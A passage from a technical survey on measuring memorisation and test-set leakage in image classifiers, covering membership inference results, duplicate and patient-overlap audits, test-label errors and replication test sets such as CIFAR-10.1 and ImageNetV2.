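| Traffic signs | More measures, starting from an ImageNet network | 99.3% | 98.9% | 0.1% |

The first two rows show that held-out accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of memorisation. The two kinds of CIFAR-10 network differ by only half a percentage point in held-out accuracy, but the attack found almost four times as many members in the standard networks as in the others. The difference is explained by the networks' confidence. The standard networks' average loss was 71 times as high on test images as on training images, compared with 1.9 times for the others.

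Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) report a similar pattern in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*. As they combined more kinds of data augmentation on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 images, held-out accuracy rose from 76.6% to 89.2% and the share of training images the attack identified fell from 19.6% to 0.18%. But a network trained on images with random patches blanked out had the same held-out accuracy as one trained without augmentation, about 76.5%, and the attack identified only half as many of its training images. Good held-out accuracy and resistance to these attacks often go together, since the same precautions improve both, but neither guarantees the other.

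Even at the higher rates, a large share of the flagged images can be non-members when members are rare. Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 images, of which 1,000 were in the training set. At the 10.3% rate, the attack flags 103 members and 99 non-members, so about half of the flagged images were not in the training set. At the 0.5% rate, it flags five members and 99 non-members. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) examined 61 published combinations of attack and dataset. Under realistic assumptions about how common members are, at least 95% of the flagged items would be true members in only 16 of those combinations.

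Attackers may also know less than these experiments assume. *ImpMIA* (2025), which proposes a rival attack, reports that LiRA found only 0.17% of CIFAR-10 training-set members at zero false positives when the attacker did not know how the target had been trained or what its data looked like. Training data can still leak when rates are low. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) note in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* that even classifiers that are not overfitted can reveal a small subset of their training data.

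Which images are exposed depends partly on chance. Jebreel and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment twelve times, changing only the random seeds. At a very strict setting, the attack flagged 4,833 images in at least one repetition but only 367 in all twelve. The ranking of images from most to least exposed was much more stable. A single run can therefore show roughly which kinds of image are at risk, but it can't provide a reliable list of memorised images.

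### What the measures disagree about

The random-label heads and the memorisation score give almost unrelated results for individual images. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between the two on CIFAR-100. Random error is unlikely to explain this, because repeated estimates of the heads' accuracy on each image correlated with one another at about 0.9.

Becker and colleagues conclude that Feldman's score measures how well a network generalises to an image from the other training images, and does not directly measure memorisation. When a network gets every training image right, the score is one minus the probability of getting the image right without having trained on it. Feldman and Zhang accept the arithmetic but see no problem with it, since a network that fits an image it could not have predicted must have memorised the label.

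An image's memorisation score depends on how unusual the image is within its collection as well as on what the network has stored. Suppose the training set contains two almost identical pictures of the red frog, and a network recognises both if it has trained on either. If only one is left out, the network still recognises both, so each has a score of 0, although the network would fail on them if both were missing. With Feldman and Zhang's random subsets, 30% of the networks trained without the first picture are also trained without the second, so the estimated score is 0.3.

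The heads have the opposite weakness, because they detect details that identify an image whether or not the classifier uses those details to choose a label. Membership inference differs from both in testing whether an attacker can tell that an image was in the training set. Suppose a network labels a picture of a green frog correctly whether or not it trained on that picture, but with 99.9% confidence if it did and 97% if it did not. The picture's memorisation score is 0, but an attacker may still be able to tell that the network trained on it. The penalty that improved held-out accuracy on ImageNet reduced the success of a simple membership test only from 64.3% to 62.3%, so suppressing one kind of memorisation may have little effect on another.

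Under Feldman's definition, held-out accuracy limits a network's average memorisation score. That average, taken over all training images, is the training accuracy minus the accuracy on images left out one at a time. For images drawn independently from one source, this difference is close to the generalisation gap, so a network with 94% held-out accuracy has an average score of at most about 0.06. It could have fully memorised 6% of its training images or depended slightly on all of them. Held-out accuracy sets no such limit on the other two kinds of memorisation, so a high score rules out pure memorisation but does not measure how much occurred.

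Even the limit on average memorisation is unreliable for comparing networks when the test images come from different people than the training images. Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, trained networks to detect prostate tumours in infrared images and in ordinary colour images of the same stained tissue, and tested them on other patients. The gap between training and test accuracy was 11.2 points for infrared and 6.2 for colour. To estimate memorisation, the researchers left out the 5% of training images that were hardest to learn and measured how much accuracy on those images fell. The drop was 4.9 points larger for the colour networks, even though their gap was smaller. The researchers attribute the infrared networks' larger gap to misleading patterns shared by many training images. Leaving out the hardest images raised the infrared networks' accuracy on new patients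 by 2.4 points, which they take as a sign that it disrupted those patterns.

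## Audits of images shared between training and test sets

Memorising the label of one training image normally gains a classifier nothing on the test set. If the test set contains a copy of that image, the memorised label earns a correct answer. Suppose that a classifier is right on 80% of new images, and that 10% of the test images are copies of training images, all of which it gets right. Its score is

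0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 100% = 82%,

two points above its accuracy on new images.

More generally, if a share d of the test images are copies, the score exceeds the accuracy on new images by

d × (accuracy on copies − accuracy on new images).

Test images that also appear in the training set can raise a very good classifier's measured accuracy only slightly. If it is right on 99% of new images and 10% of the test images are copies, the copies can add only 0.1 percentage points. Copies can also lower measured accuracy, because a classifier that memorised an image's training label gets the copy wrong if it has a different label in the test set.

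An auditor needs to know how many test images have copies in the training set and how the classifier would have done on those images if it had not trained on the copies. The count alone is not enough because the copied images may be easier or harder than the rest of the test set.

### Finding the copies

The quickest check compares hashes, short fingerprints computed from the contents of each file. Identical files have identical hashes, but saving a picture in another format changes the hash. Different files can also contain the same picture. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports this problem in malware research. Researchers in this field turn malicious programs into pictures, usually by treating each byte as the brightness of a pixel, and train image classifiers to recognise the type of malware. Repeated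 program files had been removed from one collection, MalNet-Tiny, but 14.9% of its test images still match a training image pixel for pixel, because two programs that differ only in a signing certificate, for example, can produce the same picture. Hashing the pixels instead of the files catches these cases.

A perceptual hash gives similar fingerprints to pictures that look alike, so it can detect a copy that someone has resized or compressed. It fails when all the pictures in a collection look alike. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) applied a perceptual hash with a common setting to a collection of chest X-rays that contained no duplicates, and it flagged 93% of the test images as duplicates. For their audit of brain scans, they compared pixels directly. Larson and Leach used a perceptual hash and checked its matches against the labels. On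 five of the seven malware collections they used for training, at most 0.15% of the matched pairs had different labels, compared with 50% to 99% of random pairs.

Auditors can also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network computes from each image. Similar images get similar embeddings. For each test image, they find the training image with the most similar embedding and count the pair as a match if the similarity is above a threshold. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, used embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images from the web. They called two images identical if the similarity was at least 0.98 (the maximum is 1) and nearly identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98.

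They tested these thresholds by searching for 5,000 photographs in a collection of 31,783. With a threshold of 0.98, the search found every unaltered copy and made no false matches, but it found only 8% of copies that they had rotated, cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 raised this to 16%, with at most about two false matches per ten million pairs. At that rate, comparing ImageNet's validation and training images, which makes 64 billion pairs, would produce about 13,000 false matches. The actual ImageNet search flagged fewer than 1,000 images as nearly identical, so its error rate was presumably lower. But some of the matches show the same person or object in a different pose, so they are not strictly copies.

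A person reviewing the pairs found by a duplicate search can reject false matches, but can't catch duplicates that the search missed. Reviewers also disagree about when two similar images count as copies.

### Copies in CIFAR

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, trained a small network on each CIFAR training set and used its embeddings to pair every test image with its nearest training image. A single annotator then went through the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 pairs in a row in which the two images were clearly different. The annotator counted three kinds of duplicate: exact copies, the same shot with different processing, and different shots that were hard to tell apart.

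Barz and Denzler's audit found duplicates in the training set for 286 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 of the 10,000 in CIFAR-100. The usually quoted percentages, 3.3% and 10%, also include duplicates within the test set. Barz and Denzler note that another team had put the figure for CIFAR-10 at 8%, more than twice theirs.

ResNet-110, a standard convolutional network, misclassified none of the duplicated CIFAR-10 images and 2.9% of the duplicated CIFAR-100 images, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% of the images in the full test sets. Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new pictures from the web collection that CIFAR came from. Across six networks, the error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The networks' ranking stayed the same, except that two with almost equal scores on CIFAR-10 swapped places.

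Duplicates explain only part of the rise in error. Deleting the 286 duplicates from the CIFAR-10 test set would have raised ResNet-110's error from 5.3% to about 5.4%, but Barz and Denzler replaced them with new images, and the error rose to 5.8%. The replacements were apparently harder than the average test image. On CIFAR-100, deleting the duplicates would have raised the error from 26.1% to about 28.3%, and it was 29.2% on the revised test set, so duplicates account for most of that rise.

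### Why copies lower the score on ImageNet

Ramos and colleagues classed 1.58% of ImageNet's validation images as identical to a training image and another 1.78% as nearly identical. Removing the 789 identical images raised a ResNet-50's validation accuracy from 80.4% to 81.2%. Of those 789 images, 778 were labelled differently in the two sets, and the network got 29% of these right, along with all 11 of the others.

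Ramos and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised the training images and repeats the labels it learned, which are right for the 11 images and wrong for most of the 778. The 11 images are weak evidence, because a network that is right 80% of the time would get all of 11 ordinary images right about 9% of the time. Ambiguity could also explain the results on the 778 images, since a network might give the "wrong" label to a picture that fits two classes even if that picture was not in its training set.

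There is good reason to expect ambiguity. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found 797 validation images with a pixel-identical copy in the training set, and every one had a different label there. They infer that ImageNet's makers removed copies within each class but not between classes. The surviving copies are therefore pictures that the makers had collected for two different classes. Many show one of two similar dog breeds, for example, or several objects. (The 11 images with matching labels in the newer audit are probably slightly altered copies that passed the 0.98 threshold.)

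To separate the two explanations, Vasudevan and colleagues removed the copies from the training set and retrained a ResNet-50 and ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion weights that had first been trained on a much larger collection. In the last column of the table, an answer counts as right if it matches any label that expert reviewers accepted for the picture.

| Network | Copies in training set | All validation images | Shared images | Shared images, any valid label |
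|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.0% | 26.9% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 | No | 76.0% | 40.2% | 82.1% |
| ViT-3B | Yes | 89.5% | 42.5% | 93.4% |
| ViT-3B | No | 89.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% |

When trained without the copies, ResNet-50 was 13 points more accurate on the shared images, so memorised labels had caused some of its mistakes. But it was still 36 points less accurate on them than on the validation set as a whole. Memorisation therefore explains roughly a quarter of the original 49-point shortfall. Most of the rest seems to come from ambiguity, because the shortfall nearly disappears when any valid label counts as correct. The experts' labels covered 331 of the training copies, and for 66% of those the training label was also valid.

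A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Kisel and colleagues measured accuracy with and without the 797 shared images for EfficientNetV2, which had trained on ImageNet, and for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that chose among the class names without training on ImageNet's labels. Their figures imply that EfficientNetV2 got about 27% of the shared images right and OpenCLIP about 44%. OpenCLIP's accuracy on these images was far below its overall 85%, even though it could not have memorised ImageNet's training labels.

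Most of the 0.8-point loss that Ramos and colleagues measured is therefore not due to leakage. Judging by the retrained ResNet-50, removing the copies from training would recover only about 0.2 points.

Nearly identical images usually have the same label in both sets, so they could raise the test score. Ramos and colleagues found that about 800 of 891 nearly identical images had matching labels, and ResNet-50 got 96% of those right. It is unclear how many it would have got right anyway without retraining it on a set that excludes the copies. Kisel and colleagues removed 269 near-copies confirmed by eye, and EfficientNetV2's accuracy changed by only 0.03 points.

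### Collections with many more copies

The malware collections contain far more duplicates than CIFAR or ImageNet. Larson and Leach audited ten of them, and in the eight for which they could measure a single split, between 14.6% and 50.6% of the test images had an exact copy or near-duplicate in the training set. They then kept one image from each group of near-duplicates and retrained a ResNet-50 on seven of the collections. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of the seven, including a drop from 78.7% to 70.3% on MalNet-Tiny.

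Removing duplicates also leaves fewer images to train on, which could have caused the drop. To test this, Larson and Leach added duplicates back to the training set, but only duplicates of other training images. Accuracy hardly changed, so the smaller training set was not the cause. They also compared test images with and without a duplicate in the training set, using the same trained network and adjusting for the mix of malware families. In MalNet-Tiny, the network scored 21 points higher on the test images that had a duplicate.

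The number of duplicates alone does not predict how much accuracy drops when they are removed. In Malimg, another of the collections, about a third of the test images had a near-duplicate in training, but removing the duplicates lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. The network correctly classified 99% of the remaining test images, so the duplicates could have raised its overall accuracy only slightly.

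The effect was also small in AQUA20, a collection of underwater photographs. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) reports that 94 of the 1,612 test images in the official split had a copy or near-copy in the training set. Accuracy was 91.4% with those images and 91.1% without them. The classifier was a simple linear model on top of a fixed network, which may have limited how much it could memorise.

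### Slices from the same patient

Medical collections often contain many images of one patient, and removing copies does not stop that patient's other images from appearing in both the training and test sets. Vangala and colleagues audited a popular collection of brain scans in which 28.8% of the official test images had a near-copy in the training set. When they removed those test images and scored nine networks again, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) changed by only 0.9 points on average.

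This does not show that the test was sound. Vangala and colleagues traced many of the scans to their original source, which records the patient for each scan, and 95.5% of the test images they could trace came from a patient who was also in the training set. Most of the test images left after the removal therefore probably still showed patients from the training set. The collection also combines several sources with different shares of healthy scans, so a network could score well by recognising which source a scan came from.

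Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, used that original source, which has 3,064 slices from 233 patients and no exact copies, to measure the effect of sharing patients between training and test sets. They trained four networks with two versions of five-fold cross-validation. One kept all of a patient's slices in a single fold, and the other assigned slices individually. Both versions had the same fold sizes and the same number of slices of each tumour type in each fold.

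| Network | Balanced accuracy, split by patient | Balanced accuracy, split by slice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 98.2% | 4.3 points |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 97.1% | 4.6 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.5% | 96.7% | 4.2 points |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.6% | 97.7% | 3.2 points |

For ResNet-50, the error rate was 6.1% on new patients but 1.8% with the slice-level split, less than a third as high. With only 233 patients, the size of this difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2.4 to 6.7 points. The networks' confidence also matched their accuracy better with the slice-level split, so checking confidence on the same test slices would not have revealed the problem.

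Li and Oluwadare then kept the test slices fixed and added training slices either from the test patients or from other patients with the same type of tumour. Slices from the test patients gave a statistically significant advantage in only one of the five planned tests, although all 16 exploratory estimates favoured them. Li and Oluwadare cannot tell whether the networks recognised individual patients or benefited from similar anatomy and scanner settings.

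Other tasks have shown much larger effects. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites a study of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease in which splitting brain scans by slice inflated accuracy by 29% to 55% across four datasets. The tumour networks were already about 93% accurate on new patients, so leakage could add at most about seven points. Accuracy can be inflated much more when a network can barely make the diagnosis on new patients. The same paper cites a review that found possible leakage in more than half of the surveyed studies using convolutional networks to detect Alzheimer's disease. It adds that collections of eye images can leak too, since a random split can put a patient's left eye in one set and right eye in the other.

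### Wrong labels in test sets

The conflicting labels on ImageNet's duplicate images are part of a wider problem. A test score measures agreement with the test labels, and some of those are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used datasets. They used trained networks to flag examples with doubtful labels, then showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

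The label error rates were at least 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.85% for CIFAR-100 and 5.83% for ImageNet's validation set. The true rates could be higher because the workers saw only flagged images. When experts checked a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which would bring the total closer to 20%.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using trained annotators who could consult suggestions from AI models. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of all images show objects from more than one class. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared this work with an earlier relabelling that rejected 15.7% of the original labels. The two agree on whether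 the original label is right for only 86% of images, so the error rate depends on whose rules one uses. For CIFAR-10, about 50 human votes per image give a label error rate of 0.8%.

Wrong labels are concentrated among the images that classifiers fail on. Guo found 1,892 ImageNet validation images that all 66 networks in one group got wrong, and 61% of those with a clear verdict were mislabelled. A developer who studies a good network's remaining errors may therefore be looking mostly at labelling mistakes.

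Random mistakes would lower every classifier's score, but networks can learn the mistakes that labellers make consistently in both the training and test sets. EVA-02, a large vision transformer, matched the original labels on 91.3% of the images that show at least one ImageNet class. The figures from Volkov and colleagues imply that it also matched the original label on at least a third of the 4,150 of these images whose label the annotators had rejected. Some of those rejections may be mistakes, but a network that has learned the labellers' habits gets a higher test score as a result.

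Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet networks. But on the relabelled images alone, the corrections moved NASNet, a large network, from first place to 29th, and the smaller ResNet-18 from last to first. The researchers suggest that large networks may pick up the labellers' systematic mistakes more readily. Their method of selecting these images may exaggerate the reversal. They used a ResNet-50 to flag images and propose new labels, and kept the proposals that most workers accepted. This favours networks that tend to agree with ResNet-50, as ResNet-18 probably does.

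### Classifiers pretrained on web images

Many recent classifiers are first trained on hundreds of millions of web images, which may include copies of images from public test sets. Ramos and colleagues searched LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned images. They found identical or nearly identical copies of 2,281 ImageNet validation images, or 4.6% of them. They also found such copies of 10.7% of the test images in OpenImages, a collection of photographs from Flickr.

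An OpenCLIP model trained on LAION scored 67.7% on the 2,281 ImageNet images and 53.5% on the rest. Ramos and colleagues take this as a sign that the model benefited from having seen the images, but they did not retrain it without the copies. As in their ImageNet test, the difference could also arise because pictures that appear repeatedly on the web are easier to recognise. Even if memorisation explains the whole difference, it raised the total score only from 53.5% to 54.2%, a gain of 0.6 points before rounding.

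*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also found that shared images had little effect on total scores. The researchers removed fewer than 50,000 images that matched test images from JFT-300M, a collection of some 300 million, before training their main model on it. In a separate check, they left the training images alone and removed the matching test images instead, which barely changed the results.

Published rates of overlap are hard to compare because each team uses its own detector. According to Ramos and colleagues, CLIP's developers reported overlaps of up to 21.5% with some test sets, while OpenCLIP's developers estimated 1% to 5% for LAION. The count can also depend heavily on the definition of a copy. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes a search for duplicates of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images among the 80 million tiny web pictures from which CIFAR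 came. Under one earlier definition of a near-duplicate, nearly 14 million of the pictures matched a test image. The researchers used stricter criteria and removed only 24,000.

Outsiders cannot search a secret training collection. They can try the membership tests described in the previous section, but those often miss images that were in the training set. Test images made after the collection closed are safer. CLIP's developers found overlap with most of the test sets they checked, but none with ObjectNet or Hateful Memes, which were created after CLIP's training data had been gathered.

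## New test sets collected to check old ones

By 2018, researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for almost a decade. In theory, that much adaptive reuse could have pushed the scores far above the classifiers' accuracy on fresh images. One way to check is to collect a new test set using the same procedure as the old one and score the published classifiers on it.

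Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between a classifier's two scores into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − accuracy on the old source) + (accuracy on the old source − accuracy on the new source) + (accuracy on the new source − new score).

The difference between a classifier's accuracy on an old test set and on a new one has three parts. The first is large if developers have overfitted to the old test set. The second comes from distribution shift, since nobody can repeat the original collection process exactly. The third is luck in drawing the new images, which for 10,000 images amounts to about one percentage point at most (at 95% confidence). An experimenter can measure only the total, so it is hard to work out how much of it comes from overfitting.

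### Choosing the new images

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, started with CIFAR-10. Its images come from a collection of 80 million tiny pictures, each filed under the search word that found it. The team looked up the search word for every CIFAR-10 image and kept the 25 most common words in each class. This mattered because some classes have an odd make-up. The most common search word in the airplane class, for example, is "stealth bomber".

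To build the new test set, CIFAR-10.1, one researcher looked through the CIFAR-10 images for each search word and picked similar new ones, about 9,000 in all. A second researcher removed any that were unclear or broke the original labelling rules. The team drew about 2,000 of the remaining images, keeping the same mix of search words as CIFAR-10 and leaving out near-copies of its training and test images. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete, so no classifier could influence the selection.

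For ImageNet, the team modelled its new test set on the validation set, because most papers report scores on it. They downloaded 208,145 pictures from Flickr, mostly from the year after the 2012 release of ImageNet. They sorted the search results by upload date, since Flickr's relevance ranking might depend on a network trained on ImageNet.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it. The grids also contained original validation images, so the same workers judged old and new pictures. For each class, the team sampled ten new pictures whose selection frequencies had a similar distribution to those of the validation images.

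Finally, the researchers looked at every picture and replaced the unsuitable ones, which took 33 rounds. In one round, about half of the "great white shark" pictures showed museum models or statues, so they replaced some of these with pictures of live sharks. The finished set of 10,000 images is ImageNetV2.

### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for the 34 classifiers tested on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points for the more than 60 tested on ImageNet. The table gives some examples, including random features and Fisher vectors, which are older methods that do not use deep networks.

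| Collection | Classifier | Old score | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (weakest version) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 points |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best network tested) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
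| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 points |

These drops are far too large to be luck. But all the new scores are far above guessing, and the team had removed near-copies of the training images, so memorisation alone cannot explain the scores.

The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and straight lines describe the relationship between the scores well:

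- CIFAR-10: new score = 1.69 × old score − 72.7%
- ImageNet: new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2%

### Why the slopes count against overfitting

Later networks come from more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so if tuning inflates scores, theirs should be the most inflated. Suppose four generations of networks score 90%, 92%, 94% and 96% on the old test set, but half of each gain comes from fitting those images. On new images, each generation would gain one point over the last, and a plot of new accuracy against old would have a slope of 0.5. If the gains came entirely from overfitting, the slope would be zero.

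Recht and colleagues instead found slopes above 1. On CIFAR-10, a network that scored two points higher on the old test set scored, on average, 3.4 points higher on the new one. Even tiny gains on the old set could carry over to the new one. Adding Cutout, a form of data augmentation, to one network raised its old score by 0.12 points and its new score by about 1.5.

A slope above 1 doesn't show that better networks cope especially well with new images, however. Slightly harder images would produce such a slope by themselves, as a simple model in the 2019 paper shows. In this model, each image has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Each classifier has a skill s, and its accuracy is

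Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the new images have a higher average difficulty but the same spread, the value in the outer brackets falls by the same amount for every classifier. That costs a classifier near 100% fewer percentage points than one near 50%.

The weakest CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 83.3% on the original test set to 67.9% on the new one, a decrease of 0.50 in the probit of its accuracy. The same decrease would take the best network from 98.4% to 95.0%, close to the 95.5% it scored. Uniformly harder images therefore account for nearly the whole slope of new accuracy against original accuracy on CIFAR-10.

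For ImageNet, the same calculation based on AlexNet's drop gives PNASNet an expected score of about 73.7%, which is 1.5 points higher than its actual score. Later networks may have overfitted slightly more, but luck or a wider spread of difficulty in the new images could also explain the shortfall. Recht and colleagues offer the model behind this calculation only to illustrate how a straight-line relationship could arise.

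### Could reuse have cost every classifier the same?

The slope reveals overfitting only if some classifiers overfitted more than others. If early developers chose training settings because they happened to suit the old test images, and everyone has used those settings since, all the scores would be inflated by a similar amount and the slope would not change. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot exclude this.

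However, another of their experiments makes a large constant loss unlikely on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 was split at random, so its training images are nearly fresh test images for a network that has not trained on them. The researchers retrained three network designs five times each, moving the 10,000 official test images into the training set and testing on 10,000 former training images. One design, a VGG network, scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the former training images, compared with 93.6% on the official test set and 84.9% on the new test set. If tuning had inflated the official score by eight points, the scores on the former training images should have been much lower.

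The check is imperfect because developers also choose designs that train well on those same training images. Near-copies within CIFAR-10 could also raise both scores, but by the team's own count, leaving them out would lower an official score of 93% only to about 92.4%.

The team also retuned a VGG network's training settings for the new images. The best settings raised its score on those images only from 85.3% to 85.8%, so settings that happened to favour the old images can't explain much of the drop.

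### Slightly harder images

Recht and colleagues concluded that the drops came mainly from distribution shift, probably caused by small differences in how people had selected the images. To test this on ImageNet, they made two more test sets from the same Flickr pictures. One contained only pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other contained the ten pictures in each class that workers had selected most often.

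| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change from old score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, matched to the validation set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Most often selected pictures | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

On the easiest pictures, the classifiers scored slightly higher than they had on the old test set. The choice of pictures changed the average score by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the convolutional networks newer than AlexNet. An accuracy figure for "ImageNet photographs" therefore means little without the rule people used to select them.

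The reason the new CIFAR-10 images are difficult is less clear. Networks trained to tell old test images from new ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding about 1,000 of the new images to the training set hardly improved a network's accuracy on the rest. Nine graduate students labelled the images in each set that were hardest for classifiers, and on average scored 0.8 percentage points higher on the new ones. This study was small, but it suggests that the new images are harder for networks but not for people.

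The ImageNet results are puzzling because the matched new images should have been slightly easier than the validation images. Their average selection frequency was 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the validation images.

### A bias in matching the images

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-v2 to the small number of workers who judged each picture. With about ten workers, a picture that doesn't clearly fit its label sometimes gets a high selection frequency (the share of workers who say it fits) by chance. This happens more often among unfiltered Flickr pictures than among ImageNet's validation images, which had already been filtered once.

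Suppose that workers select clear pictures 90% of the time and doubtful ones 50% of the time. Suppose also that one in ten Flickr pictures is clear, compared with nine in ten validation images. Among pictures that nine of ten workers selected, about 18% of those from Flickr and 0.3% of those from the validation set are doubtful. If an experimenter matches Flickr pictures to validation images by their votes, the new test set will therefore contain more doubtful pictures than the validation set, even though the selection frequencies look the same.

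In a simplified mathematical model, Engstrom and colleagues show that a share n/(n + c) of the new set has the intended quality and the rest is like the unfiltered pool. Here n is the number of workers per picture, and c is larger when pictures differ less in how often workers would select them. In their illustration c is 4, so the share like the unfiltered pool would be 29% with ten workers per picture and 9% with 40.

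Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 workers to judge each picture, mixing old and new pictures in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the validation images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Both figures are higher than in the first experiment, probably because these workers were better paid and had passed a screening. The bias also shows up in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with votes from five of the original workers instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

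Next, they estimated how classifiers would score on new pictures with the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. When they used the 40 workers' votes directly, the average drop fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those votes are still somewhat noisy, and a statistical model that allows for the noise reduced the drop further, to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. Selection bias therefore explains about 8 of the 11.7 points. This supports the view that the new images are harder, but makes the networks look less fragile. The workers also found the new pictures less clear.

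The correction weakens the slope argument for ImageNet. It lowers the slope from 1.13 to 1.01, plus or minus 0.09. A slope of 1 means that gains carry over in full, but the range now includes values slightly below 1. At the low end, 0.92, about 2 of the 26 points that separate PNASNet from AlexNet on the old validation set would not carry over.

### Wrong and missing labels

Some of the remaining drop may come from scoring each answer against a single official label, even when the image shows several objects. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 34.4% of ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label, compared with 30.0% of the validation images.

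One study scored 315 ImageNet classifiers by comparing each image's valid labels with the same number of the classifier's highest-ranked labels. If an image had three valid labels, for example, the study used the classifier's top three. This method requires a full list of valid labels for every image. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes how people made these lists for ImageNetV2. A network proposed labels for all 10,000 images, 14 people checked them, and five annotators with more experience reviewed the 6,425 images with too much disagreement.

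The new rule substantially narrowed the gap between the two test sets, and Anzaku and colleagues consider images with several labels a primary cause of the drop. The estimate they cite suggests a smaller role, because an extra 4.4% of images with several labels can lower a score by at most 4.4 points if classifiers do equally well on each kind of image in both sets. The rule also allows more guesses on images with more labels, which may explain part of the narrowing.

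Wrong labels may also explain part of the drop in accuracy. The 66 classifiers that Guo tested on the validation images all failed on the same 7.3% of ImageNetV2 images, and about two thirds of those were mislabelled. These mislabelled images make up about 4.8% of the new set, compared with 2.2% for such images in the old one, which would account for about 2.6 points of each classifier's drop. This estimate is rough, because different people relabelled the two sets under different rules. Volkov and colleagues believe that ImageNet's structural problems carried over to ImageNetV2 at a similar rate.

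### Re-tests of newer classifiers

Researchers still use ImageNetV2 to check newer classifiers. For example, *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports ImageNetV2 scores for networks that learn mainly from unlabelled images.

Guo's 2026 study allows a comparison between old and new images of similar difficulty. Guo tested 36 classifiers outside the group of 66, some of them pretrained on billions of images, on pictures that at least 50 of the 66 had got wrong and whose labels people had confirmed. The 36 classifiers were right on 44% of 444 such validation images and 45% of 265 such ImageNetV2 images. They did no better on the old images than on the new ones, as one would expect if the drop comes mostly from a larger number of hard or badly labelled images in ImageNetV2. With so few images, though, a difference of several points could have gone unnoticed.

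Researchers have largely accepted this explanation. In October 2026, Fregonara and colleagues attributed most of the drops on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to distribution shift.

### The lost MNIST digits

A better experiment would use images that the makers of a collection had set aside at the start. MNIST comes close, because its makers never released 50,000 of their test digits. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed these from NIST's original scans. They compared their versions with the published training digits to work out how the makers had cropped, shrunk and centred each digit.

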